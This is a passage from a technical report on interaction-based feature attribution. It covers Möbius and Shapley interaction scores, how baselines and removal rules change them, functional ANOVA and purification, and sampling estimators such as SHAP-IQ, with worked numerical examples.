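Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call this saturation, a term they take from Janizek and colleagues, who found the same pattern in film reviews. When several negative adjectives describe one film, they interact positively because each additional adjective has less effect on an already negative verdict. The interaction has the opposite sign to the adjectives' own effects.

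The positive score of 0.558 for all three sentences corrects for overlap that the pair scores have subtracted too many times. If each sentence is sufficient alone, the single scores are 1 each and the pair scores are −1 each, so the triple must score 1 to bring the total back to 1. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that the three sentences achieve something together that pairs cannot.

The OR-only list from the section on the Möbius score is more readable here, since an OR interaction is active when at least one member of its set is present. It gives 0.558 to all three sentences, 0.429 to {1,2}, 0.013 to {1,3} and 0 to everything else. These scores also sum to 1, and they fit a simple account: any sentence works for 43 names, either of the first two works for 33, and for one name either sentence 1 or sentence 3 works. (The averages alone cannot prove that the individual names divide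 in this way.)

In a second test, Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld split sentence 1 into "The last letter", 'of "Bill"' and 'is "l"'. Without the demonstration, the model failed on 76 names this time. On those names, its accuracy with each phrase alone was 0.605, 0.855 and 1.000 respectively, and all the pair scores were again negative. Based on these results, they suggest that chain-of-thought prompts may work by emphasising key phrases rather than by guiding the model through the steps.

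The suggestion is plausible for this prompt, but the evidence is limited to one task and one worked example, and the scores measure only whether the right letters appeared in the response. The fragment 'is "l"' may have led the model to write out the steps itself, in which case the reasoning would still have mattered.

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld also examined sentiment analysis, using 100 film-review sentences and a version of BERT trained to classify them. The features were the model's internal representations of the words, taken separately at each layer. They scored single words by the pure indirect effect and pairs by the Möbius score. "Not" and "bad" each had a negative score, and the pair had a strongly positive one, as one would hope. "Jolly" and "surprise" each had a positive score, and the pair had a negative one, another case of saturation.

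Pair scores made up a larger share of the total effect in the lower layers and fell to zero by the last layer, while the share from single scores rose. The change across the middle layers is a finding about this model, but pair scores must be zero at the last layer because the classifier uses only the representation of a special marker token there, and one feature cannot form a pair.

### Should a pair of negative words score positive?

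Tsang and colleagues reject such scores as explanations. Their example is the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", which the model classifies as negative. Shapley-Taylor gives "bad" and "awful" a positive pair score, but they argue that people expect a negative one. They also argue that whether two words interact is separate from what the two contribute. ArchAttribute measures the contribution and gives the pair a negative score.

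They support this by comparing each method's scores with human sentiment labels for phrases, using only the highest and lowest tenth of the scores. ArchAttribute's scores correlated with the labels at 0.836, compared with 0.286 for Shapley-Taylor and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index. But the labels describe the sentiment of a whole phrase, which is close to what v(S) measures, while an interaction term excludes the words' separate effects by design. The comparison is a good reason to show users v(S) when they want to know how a phrase reads, but it doesn't show that the interaction scores are wrong.

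### One sign for redundancy and synergy

Another objection is that even if interaction is worth measuring, one signed number cannot describe it. The dispute began in information theory, where interaction information measures how several sources jointly inform us about a variable. A positive value indicates synergy, information available only from the sources together, and a negative value indicates redundancy, information that each source provides on its own. *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) points out that when a system has both, the measure gives only their difference. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, had already traced the negative values to this mixing of synergy and redundancy and proposed separate quantities that are never negative.

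Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to feature attribution in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. Their smallest example is a model with three inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. An absent input is set to 0 or 1 at random, and v uses the average output. If any input is absent, the average is 1/2 whatever the other two are. When all three are present, the output is 0 or 1. The Möbius scores are therefore 0 for each input and each pair, and −1/2 or 1/2 for the triple.

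Their theorem describes what happens to the pair scores. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of the three-way score, −1/4 or 1/4, although no pair has any effect of its own. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair 0, so someone who looks only at pairs sees no interaction at all. (The zeros require an index that also scores the triple. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor's weights give each pair 1/6 in absolute value and Faith-Shap's give 1/4.)

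Aghilar and colleagues replace the pair scores with three numbers per feature. A feature's gain is the amount by which the prediction error falls when that feature is added to others already present.

- Uniqueness is the smallest gain over all sets of other features.
- Redundancy is the gain when the feature is alone, minus the smallest gain.
- Synergy is the largest gain, minus the gain when the feature is alone.

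Each input in the example has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1/2.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title, and Aghilar and colleagues state that it is not a universal impossibility result. The example shows that pair scores represent a three-way effect poorly, while the full Möbius list has a separate entry for that effect. The example has no redundancy, so it cannot show a score mixing redundancy with synergy.

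The sign of the score is a more serious problem. The triple scores −1/2 whenever the correct output is 0, so a reader who interprets negative scores as redundancy would be wrong on half of all inputs. Measuring error instead of output partly fixes this. If v is the reduction in error, the triple's Möbius score is 1/2 for every input.

GPT-2, an older language model, provides evidence that the two mechanisms occur together in a trained model. Aghilar and colleagues studied ten of its attention heads, components that pass information between words, on sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. For each pair of heads, they recorded the largest positive and negative joint effects over all sets of other heads. Among the three heads that copy names, the pairs averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy. Averaging positive and negative effects together could hide much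 of this. However, a mean over three pairs cannot establish that both effects occur within the same pair.

For the three-sentence prompt, the new profile is consistent with the saturation reading. Counting a wrong answer as an error of 1, sentence 1 has a gain of 1.000 alone, 0.013 after sentence 2, 0.429 after sentence 3 and 0 after both. Its redundancy is 1.000, and its uniqueness and synergy are 0. Sentences 2 and 3 also have only redundancy, with scores of 0.987 and 0.571 respectively. The redundancy scores sum to 2.558, so the profile does not satisfy efficiency. It also does not show which sentences duplicate each other.

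Each of these gains is a difference between two values of v, so anyone with the full Möbius list can compute it. The objection applies to reports that leave out interactions above pairs, and to inferring a mechanism from a score's sign. That inference fails for this prompt even with the full list, because the positive three-way score comes from overlap.

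## How the reference values change the terms to be recovered

In the shared model, an absent feature had the value 0, and in the letter-joining prompt, it was a deleted sentence. A different baseline gives the same model different interaction terms, so an identifiable scheme has to return different scores. This dependence is easy to forget when the baseline looks natural, as both of these do.

The model f = x₁x₂ at the input (3,2) is enough to show this:

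| Baseline | Baseline prediction | {1} | {2} | {1,2} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| (0,2) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (4,3) | 12 | −3 | −4 | 1 | −6 |

Each row contains the Möbius scores for its baseline, so it is efficient and has full recovery. The 6 units assigned to the pair under the baseline (0,0) are assigned to feature 1 under (0,2), because feature 2 already has its baseline value there and cannot contribute. The model's interaction term therefore has no definite value until someone chooses a baseline.

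To see what does stay fixed, we can write the model around a general baseline (b₁,b₂):

x₁x₂ = b₁b₂ + b₂(x₁ − b₁) + b₁(x₂ − b₂) + (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)

The four parts are the baseline prediction and the terms for {1}, {2} and {1,2}. The product in the {1,2} term has coefficient 1 for every baseline, because moving the baseline amounts to replacing each xᵢ with (xᵢ − bᵢ) + bᵢ, and multiplying this out adds only products of fewer features. The value of the {1,2} term still changes, because its factors are the differences between the features and the baseline. It is 3 · 2 = 6 with baseline (0,0) and 2 · 1 = 2 with baseline (1,1).

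For any smooth model f with two features, the pair's term is the integral of the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the rectangle between baseline and input. Changing the baseline changes the rectangle but not the derivative.

The shared model behaves the same way. If we move its baseline from (0,0,0,0) to (0,0,½,½), the baseline prediction is still 1 and there are still 24 units to attribute. The terms of {1} and {2} stay at 4 and 2, but {1,2} rises from 6 to 9, {1,2,3} and {1,2,4} rise from 0 to 3 each, and the full set falls from 12 to 3. The coefficient of the four-way product is still 12, but 9 of those units now go to the smaller sets. The Shapley values change from 10, 8, 3 and 3 to 11.25, 9.25, 1.75 and 1.75.

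Changing the baseline therefore never raises a model's order. It can change the terms to be recovered, but not whether the model meets the condition for recovery up to order k.

### Three ways to remove a feature

A fixed baseline is only one convention for absent features. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, compare three. Let F_S(x) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their input values and the others vary. The rules differ in how the others vary:

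- Baseline removal sets the absent features to fixed values.
- Marginal removal draws the absent features from the data, ignoring the values of the features that are present.
- Conditional removal draws them only from cases in which the present features have their input values.

In each case v(S) = F_S(x) − F_∅, and the Möbius formula turns v into terms. As functions of x, these terms add up to the model, so each rule decomposes the whole model. Shapley values based on marginal removal are often called "interventional SHAP", and those based on conditional removal "observational SHAP".

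Even baseline removal allows many choices of reference value. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the population mean, draws from the training data, and references specific to one type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, marginal removal gives the same terms as a baseline at the mean. They also prove that conditional and marginal removal are the same if the features are independent, and that both then match the mean baseline if the model is linear in each feature separately. The shared model meets this last condition, so the baseline of ½ for features 3 and 4 has the same effect as averaging over two independent coin flips.

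### An interaction in a model that has none

When features are correlated, conditional removal can create terms that appear nowhere in the model. For example, the model f = x₁ does not depend on feature 2. But if both features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, knowing that x₂ = 2 raises the expected value of x₁, and therefore of f, from 0 to 1.

At the input (2,2), the average output is 0 with no features present, 2 with only feature 1, 1 with only feature 2, and 2 with both. The Möbius scores are 2 for feature 1, 1 for feature 2, and 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 for the pair. They sum to 2, the prediction minus the average prediction, so efficiency holds. But all three scores are nonzero, even though the model has only one term. Marginal removal, or a baseline at the mean, gives the correct scores of 2, 0 and 0.

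The Shapley values under conditional removal are 1.5 and 0.5, so feature 2 gets a quarter of the credit even though the model doesn't depend on it. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v, and adding feature 2 to the empty set increases v by 1. All the theorems about schemes in the earlier sections still hold, but they guarantee recovery of the terms in v, which conditional removal has made different from the terms in f.

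*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, by Bordt and von Luxburg, contains a similar example with f = x₁ + x₂. When the features have correlation ρ, conditional removal gives the terms (1 + ρ)x₁, (1 + ρ)x₂ and −ρ(x₁ + x₂). The Shapley value of feature 1 is then (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂, so it changes with x₂ even though the model is additive. With ρ = 0.5 and x₁ = 2, the Shapley value is 2 if x₂ = 2, but 3 if x₂ = −2. The paper's recovery theorem therefore requires either marginal removal or independent features.

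### Why a sum of functions needs constraints

Statisticians met the same difficulty when fitting models of the form

f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁,x₂)

Such a sum is not unique, because we can add any function of x₁ to f₁ and subtract it from f₁₂ without changing any prediction. No amount of data can distinguish the two versions, so statisticians call the component functions unidentifiable.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show how far the interpretations can diverge. One of their examples, with the coefficients filled in, is

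x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1

The left side has two main effects and an interaction, while the right side has one interaction and a constant. If the features are independent standard normals, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance on the left and all of it on the right. The coefficients of a regression written in either form are statistically identifiable, but as Lengerich and colleagues point out, this does not make them meaningful.

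To get a unique answer, we have to add a constraint. Baseline removal supplies one, since it requires each term to be 0 whenever any of its features has its baseline value. The functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, replaces the single point with an average. For a density w(x) over the inputs, it requires that for every set T and every feature i in T

∫ f_T(x_T) w(x) dxᵢ dx₋T = 0

where x_T contains the features in T and x₋T the rest. In words, each term averages to 0 over any one of its features, whatever the values of its other features. An equivalent condition is that f_T is orthogonal to every function of a smaller subset of its features, so a term contains nothing that fewer features could have expressed. If all the probability lies at one baseline point and the features vary independently around nothing else, the average is simply the value at that point, and the baseline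 constraint is the limiting case.

Fumagalli and colleagues use the name "functional ANOVA" for the decompositions from all three removal rules, but the orthogonality holds in general only for independent features. With a correlation of 0.5, the four constraints give different terms at (2,2):

| Constraint | x₁: {1} | x₁: {2} | x₁: {1,2} | x₁x₂: {1} | x₁x₂: {2} | x₁x₂: {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
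| Baseline at the mean, (0,0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Marginal removal | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Conditional removal | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Orthogonal functional ANOVA | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

For x₁x₂, the terms in the baseline row sum to 4, while those in each of the other rows sum to 3.5 because the average output is 0.5. Although the model is a single product, its interaction term ranges from 0.5 to 4.5 depending on the reference values.

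The last row also shows that a method can take correlations into account without producing false interactions. The orthogonal decomposition uses the joint distribution too, yet it returns the additive model correctly. It fits the smaller terms together to explain as much of the output as possible, whereas conditional removal attributes to each feature everything that feature can explain alone and then corrects the double counting with an interaction.

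### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues compute the orthogonal decomposition for models that are constant within bins, such as decision trees. In these models, each interaction is a table of numbers. Their purification algorithm subtracts the weighted mean of each row from that row and adds it to the main effect of the feature that indexes the rows. It does the same for the columns, and repeats until every row and column averages to 0. Finally, it moves the means of the main effects into the intercept. The algorithm processes larger tables first, so that the means it subtracts from them can pass down through the smaller ones. Every step moves a number from one part of the sum to another, so no prediction changes.

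The AND function of two binary features is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. In this example, all four combinations of feature values are equally common, and the interaction table initially contains the whole function.

1. The row for x₁ = 0 contains 0 and 0, and the row for x₁ = 1 contains 0 and 1. Their means, 0 and ½, go to the main effect of x₁. The second row becomes −½ and ½.
2. The column means are now −¼ and ¼. They go to the main effect of x₂, which leaves ¼ where the features agree and −¼ where they differ.
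3. The main effect of x₁ has a mean of ¼, which goes to the intercept.

At (1,1), the output of 1 is the sum of an intercept of ¼, two main effects of ¼ each and an interaction of ¼. With a baseline of (0,0), the interaction would account for the entire output.

The OR function ends with an intercept of ¾, main effects of ¼ and an interaction of −¼ at (1,1). This interaction has the same shape and size as AND's but the opposite sign. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that AND and OR have an identical interaction, XOR, and differ only in their other effects. Their conclusion overlooks the sign, which a reader needs to tell whether two features reinforce or replace each other.

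The sign is also the part that survives a change of reference. The quantity

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. Any constant or main effect cancels out of it, so purification can't alter it. It plays the same role for binary features as the coefficient of the product x₁x₂ did above.

How this fixed amount is spread over the table depends on the density. Suppose the two features agree in 80% of cases, with (0,0) and (1,1) equally common and the two disagreements equally common. The interaction for AND is then 0.1 where the features agree and −0.4 where they differ. At (1,1) it has dropped from 0.25 to 0.1, although the function is the same. Lengerich and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that effects only make sense together with a data distribution. They recommend the true distribution, which one has to estimate, and they try uniform weights, observed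 frequencies and smoothed frequencies.

When the weights are equal along the rows or the columns, one pass is enough. For other densities, Lengerich and colleagues give a bound under which the remaining excess at least halves with each step. This bound seems too optimistic for strongly dependent features. If two binary features agree in 99% of cases, the row and column means shrink by only about 2% per step after the first large correction.

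In additive models trained on several datasets, the effects before and after purification differed greatly, with some contradictions. Effects read directly from the fitted tables may therefore be artifacts of the training procedure.

### A removal rule for every decomposition

The removal rules and the statistical constraints are two ways to describe the same choice. Bordt and von Luxburg consider value functions that satisfy two mild conditions: the value of the full set is the prediction, and the value of S depends only on the features in S. (They don't subtract the baseline prediction.) The Möbius scores of every such value function form a decomposition. Conversely, given any decomposition, let v(S) be the sum of the parts that involve only features in S. By Möbius inversion, the Möbius scores of this v are the parts of the decomposition. These value functions and decompositions therefore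 correspond one to one.

Scores can therefore satisfy identifiability and still credit a feature that the model doesn't use. For example, f = x₁ can be split artificially into 0 for feature 1, x₂ for feature 2, and x₁ − x₂ for the pair. The value function is then v({1}) = 0, v({2}) = x₂ and v({1,2}) = x₁. At (2,2) the Möbius scores are 0, 2 and 0. They add up to the prediction and recover every term of this decomposition, but they give all the credit to feature 2, which the model doesn't use.

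Full recovery is therefore always relative to a decomposition, and the Möbius score achieves it for any decomposition. Full recovery can show that a scheme faithfully represents the terms in v, but the choice of v must be justified separately.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, by Gevaert and Saeys, extends the correspondence beyond Shapley values. They describe each removal-based method by three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and which weights turn the results into scores. The behaviour can be a single prediction or the loss on a dataset, and removal can mean retraining the model without the feature. They prove that every valid additive decomposition is an instance of one general removal-based construction, and that each method in their class is a value or interaction index of some cooperative game.

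Gevaert and Saeys also note that methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict each other, even when the axioms supposedly single out one method. As the f = x₁ example shows, this can happen because the axioms single out one rule for each v, and the methods use different v. They therefore propose "functional axioms", which guarantee how an explanation responds to the function itself. This seems the right repair, because the requirement that an ignored feature should score 0 is attractive for what it implies about f, and its game-theoretic version does not ensure that.

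### True to the model or true to the data

In *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between removal rules in Chen and colleagues' terms, with marginal removal being "true to the model" and conditional removal "true to the data".

The argument for marginal removal is that it shows how the model uses its inputs. Langbein and colleagues prove a version of this for survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. If a feature has no effect in the model but depends on another feature whose effect changes over time, its marginal term is 0 but its conditional term is not. Someone auditing a bank's model to see whether it uses an applicant's gender would want the marginal term. Someone who suspects that income is a proxy for gender may find the conditional term more useful,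 because it shows that knowing gender helps predict the score.

The objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on combinations of feature values that hardly ever occur, which Fumagalli and colleagues call extrapolation. If an applicant's age and years of employment vary separately, some inputs will describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The training data don't constrain the model's output on such inputs, but that output is still used to compute the scores.

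If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make the same prediction for every case that can arise. At (2,2), with both means 0, marginal removal gives x₁, x₂ and their interaction scores of 2, 0 and 0 in the first model and 0, 2 and 0 in the second. Conditional removal gives them scores of 2, 2 and −2 in both models.

Fumagalli and colleagues arrange explanations along two scales rather than recommending a single one. The first scale is the influence of the feature distribution, which rises from baseline to marginal to conditional removal. The second is the influence of higher-order interactions, which is lowest for "pure" effects, measured with all other features absent, and higher for "partial" and "full" effects. A user is supposed to place their question on both scales and choose the explanation that matches.

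That advice is sensible, but one of the two goals is more compatible than the other with identifiability as the earlier sections tested it. A rule that finds an interaction in f = x₁ does not recover the model's terms, even if it describes the data well. Bordt and von Luxburg similarly observe that the recovery theorem supports marginal removal on statistical grounds, without any causal argument.

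### Combinations that never occur

The orthogonal functional ANOVA seems to avoid this problem, since it depends on the model only where there are data and still returns additive models correctly. But it is unique only if there are enough data. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit form of the decomposition for categorical features with any pattern of dependence, building each term from functions whose values are 1, −1 or 0 divided by the probability of the feature combination. This fits the AND example, where the interaction was four times as large in absolute value for the combinations that were four times as rare.

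They prove that the decomposition is unique if every combination of categories has a positive probability. When some combinations never occur, several decompositions can satisfy the constraints. With two perfectly correlated binary features, only (0,0) and (1,1) occur, so the decomposition has to reproduce only two outputs. An intercept and a main effect of either feature can do this. If (1,1) is the only combination that never occurs, an intercept and two main effects fit the other three outputs exactly, so no interaction is needed, whatever the model would output at (1,1).

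Ferrere and colleagues attribute this non-uniqueness to the data rather than to a defect in the method. They prefer the simplest decomposition and build it greedily, starting with main effects and adding a new component only if the existing ones can't express it. In one test the model was the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, with x₃ always equal to x₂. The procedure gave feature 3 no component, although the model's formula uses it. Feature 2 came earlier in the list and its component already expressed feature 3's effect, so listing feature 3 before feature 2 would have left feature 2 without a component instead.

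Real tables are missing many combinations of feature values. A dataset on mushrooms has 8,124 rows, but its 22 features allow about 10¹⁴ combinations. Main effects alone reproduced the classifier's outputs almost perfectly, so no interactions are needed to explain its outputs on the observed mushrooms, though the classifier may still contain some. In a dataset of poker hands, main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance, as expected, because the value of a hand depends on how its cards combine.

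### The scale of the output

Interaction terms also depend on the scale used for the prediction. The hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among those who have not yet had it. In the Cox model, the standard survival model, the logarithm of the hazard is a sum of separate feature effects. Suppose the baseline hazard is 1, one feature doubles it and another triples it, so the hazard is 6 with both present. The features then have individual scores of 1 and 2, and their interaction has a score of 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. On the logarithmic scale, the individual scores are 0.69 and 1.10, and the interaction score is 0.

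Langbein and colleagues prove that such interactions arise whenever one decomposes the hazard or survival probability of a Cox model with independent features. They presumably assume that at least two features have an effect. The same issue arises with a classifier, because effects that add up in its log-odds do not add up in its probabilities. Both scales are valid, so a report of an interaction is incomplete unless it states which one was used.

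Their results on time-dependent effects follow the pattern of the product x₁x₂. If the log-hazard contains an interaction that changes over time, smaller subsets of the interacting features can also appear to have changing effects. For example, with a baseline of (1,1), the interaction t · x₁x₂ produces the single-feature terms t(x₁ − 1) and t(x₂ − 1). On the log-hazard scale, time dependence can spread only to smaller sets, but on the hazard and survival scales it can spread to larger ones as well.

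### Can attribution do without a reference?

*Feature Attribution from First Principles*, by Taimeskhanov and Garreau, shows that a method cannot attribute the whole prediction without a reference if it satisfies sensitivity, their name for the requirement that a feature with no effect on the output scores 0. The proof is the first section's argument about a constant model, whose output would have to be attributed to features that do not affect it.

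They derive two more contradictions by strengthening other axioms:

- A local version of sensitivity requires a feature to score 0 if the output does not respond to it near the input. Take a model that outputs 1 if x₁ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, with a negative baseline. For an input far above 0, neither feature matters nearby, so both score 0, yet completeness requires a total of 1.
- Strong symmetry requires interchangeable features to score the same even if their values differ. Take a model that counts how many of two features are at least 0, at the input (1,−1) with a baseline of (−1,−1). Completeness, sensitivity and linearity give the scores 1 and 0, while strong symmetry requires ½ and ½.

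Taimeskhanov and Garreau take this as a sign that the usual axioms are too rigid, because almost any change to them leads to incoherence. I find the examples less damaging. The original axioms are consistent once the baseline is fixed, as the Shapley value shows. Strong symmetry is also an odd requirement, since it would give two applicants' features equal credit for a threshold that only one of them passed. The local version fails because efficiency concerns the difference between two points, which may be far apart.

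Taimeskhanov and Garreau also object that the axioms leave too little choice. Completeness and sensitivity already determine the scores for any model that uses only one feature. If a method also satisfies linearity and a continuity condition, its score for each feature equals the model's slope in that feature at any chosen point, multiplied by the feature's change from baseline to input, plus a remainder. The remainder is at most a multiple of the model's greatest curvature. For nearly linear models, all such methods therefore resemble Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's value by the slope at the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that these methods may share its known faults, such as a tendency to act as an edge detector on images.

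The bound is informative only when the curvature is small. For x₁x₂ on the unit square, the bound is at least 2, while the total to be attributed between (0,0) and (1,1) is only 1. The schemes in this report differ on models with strong interactions, and the theorem does not rule out those differences. The continuity condition also excludes Integrated Gradients, because a ripple of tiny height but steep slope across the path barely changes the model's outputs, yet can change the scores by any amount.

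The alternative starts with models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, which are simple enough that one can decide on their scores directly. Continuous models are limits of weighted sums of these models, so linearity and continuity extend the chosen scores to all continuous models. In the two-feature example of *First Principles*, feature 1's score is the average of f(x₁,y) over all y between 0 and 1, and feature 2's score is the corresponding average over feature 1.

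For f = x₁, this rule gives feature 1 a score of x₁ and feature 2 a score of ½, whatever the input. Dropping completeness and sensitivity has let the rule credit a feature that f ignores, as conditional removal did. The construction also still depends on a choice of reference, because choosing scores for the boxes means choosing a measure over the inputs, and different measures reproduce the marginal and conditional averages for single features. The choice of measure replaces the choice of baseline, and a user is less likely to notice it.

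## Models with many features: do estimated scores keep the properties?

The scores so far were computed from complete lists of outputs, sixteen for the shared model and eight for the letter-joining prompt. With 20 features, computing all the Möbius scores takes 1,048,576 model calls, or about twelve days for a single prediction at one call per second. For a film review of 300 words, no computer could finish the list. The scores for such models have to be estimated from a sample of outputs, and the estimates can satisfy one of the two properties but not the other.

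### An accurate total from inaccurate terms

The Möbius score of a set of m features is an alternating sum of 2^m outputs. If each output has independent noise of standard deviation s, the variances add, so the score has an error of 2^(m/2) · s. That is 2s for two features, 4s for four and 32s for ten. Ren and colleagues point out the same growth in the variance. Averaging repeated runs reduces the error only by the square root of the number of runs, so reducing the ten-feature score's error from 32s to s takes 1,024 runs of each of its 1,024 inputs, or about a million model calls.

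These errors cancel in the total. Möbius inversion works the same way on noisy outputs as on exact ones, so the scores still add up to the measured prediction minus the measured baseline prediction. That difference has an error of about 1.4s, however many features there are. Each Shapley value has an even smaller error because it averages over many outputs. With ten features and one noisy measurement of every output, that error is about 0.22s.

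An estimator can also force its scores to add up to the correct total. KernelSHAP, for example, does this with a constraint in the regression it uses to fit Shapley values, and anyone can rescale a list of scores to a known sum. An estimator can't force recovery this way, because the correct terms are unknown. Recovery requires an assumption about the outputs outside the sample, for example that few terms are non-zero or that none involves more than k features.

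### A pairs-only fit to the shared model

Suppose we wrongly assume that the shared model has no terms above order 2. We fit a constant, four single-feature terms and six pair terms to its sixteen outputs by ordinary least squares, which gives the Faith-Banzhaf scores mentioned earlier. The fit approximates 12x₁x₂x₃x₄ with lower-order terms, which adds 2.25 to the constant, −3 to each feature's coefficient and 3 to each pair's coefficient.

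| Set | True term | Plain fit | Plain fit, rescaled to 24 | Fit forced through baseline and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.86 |
| {2} | 2 | −1 | −1.33 | −0.14 |
| {3} and {4}, each | 0 | −3 | −4 | −2.14 |
| {1,2} | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9.43 |
| each of the other five pairs | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3.43 |
| Sum | 12 | 18 | 24 | 24 |

All ten scores from the plain fit are wrong, although the fit explains 93% of the variance in the outputs. Rescaling corrects the total but makes nine of the ten scores worse, doubling the error for {1,2}. The constrained fit moves the scores for single features closer to their terms and the scores for pairs further away. Both corrected lists have the right sum, so checking only the sum would not reveal their errors.

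Sampling can also miss interactions among many features. A random mask that keeps each feature with probability ½ keeps all members of a set of m features only once in 2^m masks on average. In the shared model, the four-way term appears only in the output for the full input. If a sample contained only the other fifteen outputs, scores of 4, 2 and 6 would fit it perfectly but leave out half the total.

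### SHAP-IQ: random draws that cannot change the total

*SHAP-IQ* covers the whole class of schemes that Grabisch and Roubens characterised, whose scores are weighted sums of joint effects. It rearranges each sum so that every v(T) appears once:

A(S) = Σ γ(S,T) · v(T), summed over all T

The weight γ(S,T) depends only on how many features S has, how many T has and how many they share. One model call therefore contributes to the estimates of all the scores at once. The estimator has three steps:

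1. Run the model on all the smallest and largest sets, and compute their part of the sum exactly.
2. Draw K of the remaining sets at random, each with a known probability p(T).
3. Average γ(S,T) · v(T)/p(T) over the draws and add the result to the exact part.

Dividing by p(T) compensates for drawing some sets more often than others. p(T) cancels in the expected value of one draw, Σ p(T) · γ(S,T) · v(T)/p(T), so the estimator is unbiased. If one draw's contribution has variance σ², the probability that the average of K draws is off by more than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²). Halving the typical error takes four times as many draws.

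For the Shapley value of feature i, the rearranged sum is

φ(i) = v(N)/n + Σ c(|T|) · v(T) · [1(i ∈ T) − |T|/n]

where N is the full set, 1(i ∈ T) is 1 if T contains i and 0 otherwise, and c(t) = 1/[(n − 1) · C(n − 2, t − 1)]. The sum covers every T except the empty and full sets. Take the shared model, draw sets with probability proportional to c, and stop after one draw, which happens to be {1,2}. The estimated scores are 28, 28, −16 and −16. The true ones are 10, 8, 3 and 3, so the estimates are dreadful, but they sum to exactly 24.

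This happens because the square bracket, summed over all features, gives |T| − |T| = 0, so each draw moves credit between features without changing the total. *SHAP-IQ* proves the same for the top-order scores of the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index. For example, for pairs under the Shapley interaction index, the weights of the draw {1,2} sum to 0: ⅓ for the pair {1,2}, −⅙ for each of the four pairs that share one feature with it, and ⅓ for {3,4}.

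For sets of k features, the proof groups the sets S by the number j of features they share with T. For the Shapley interaction index, the factorials combine into a constant times Σ (−1)^j C(k,j), which is (1 − 1)^k = 0. The Shapley-Taylor weights also multiply each term by a polynomial in j of degree below k, and the sum is still 0 for any such polynomial.

The Shapley-Taylor estimates are efficient because the first step computes the scores of all smaller sets exactly. For n-Shapley values, the single-feature estimates have the right total before correction, and the Bernoulli corrections cancel in the sum, so the total stays right even if the pair scores are badly estimated.

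*SHAP-IQ* reports, from a numerical check without a proof, that Faith-Shap lacks this property. The draw {1,2} confirms this. Its weights are 0.3 for {1,2}, −0.2 for each of the four pairs that share one feature with {1,2}, and 0.3 for {3,4}, which sum to −0.2. This affects only SHAP-IQ's estimates of Faith-Shap, since the regression usually used for Faith-Shap constrains the total.

Estimated scores have no comparable guarantee of recovery. When a model has no terms above order k, SHAP-IQ's estimates of n-Shapley values equal the model's terms on average, but the estimates from any single run differ from them. Shapley-Taylor is a partial exception because its scores below order k are computed without random sampling.

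The experiments used film reviews of fourteen words and images divided into fourteen regions, so the estimates could be compared with exact scores computed from 16,384 model calls. SHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than sampling random orders of the features, the previous method for the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor. Regression did better than SHAP-IQ for Faith-Shap on the reviews. On artificial models with 30 features and 50 random interactions, SHAP-IQ beat every alternative, including regression.

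Oddly, charts of n-Shapley values up to order 4 were more accurate when they left out the random draws and used only the exact part from the first step. This version is biased but still efficient, because the draws never contributed to the total.

### Estimating all the Möbius scores at once

*Unlocking the Game* (Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije, 2025) estimates the full Möbius list and derives Shapley values from it. Its method, GEM-FIX, looks for scores whose sums match the sampled values v(S). A sample of 2,000 outputs gives 2,000 equations, but 100 features have 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 scores, so infinitely many lists fit. GEM-FIX favours the one with the smallest sum of squares. It allows some error on most sampled sets but requires an exact match for the full input, so the list is efficient by construction.

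In the solution, each sampled set S gets one number α(S), and the Möbius score of any set T is the sum of α(S) over all sampled sets that contain T. There is therefore one unknown per sampled set instead of one per possible interaction. The equations need only the number of non-empty subsets that each pair of sampled sets S and S′ has in common, which is 2^|S ∩ S′| − 1. Each S adds α(S) · (2^|S| − 1)/|S| to the Shapley value of every feature in it.

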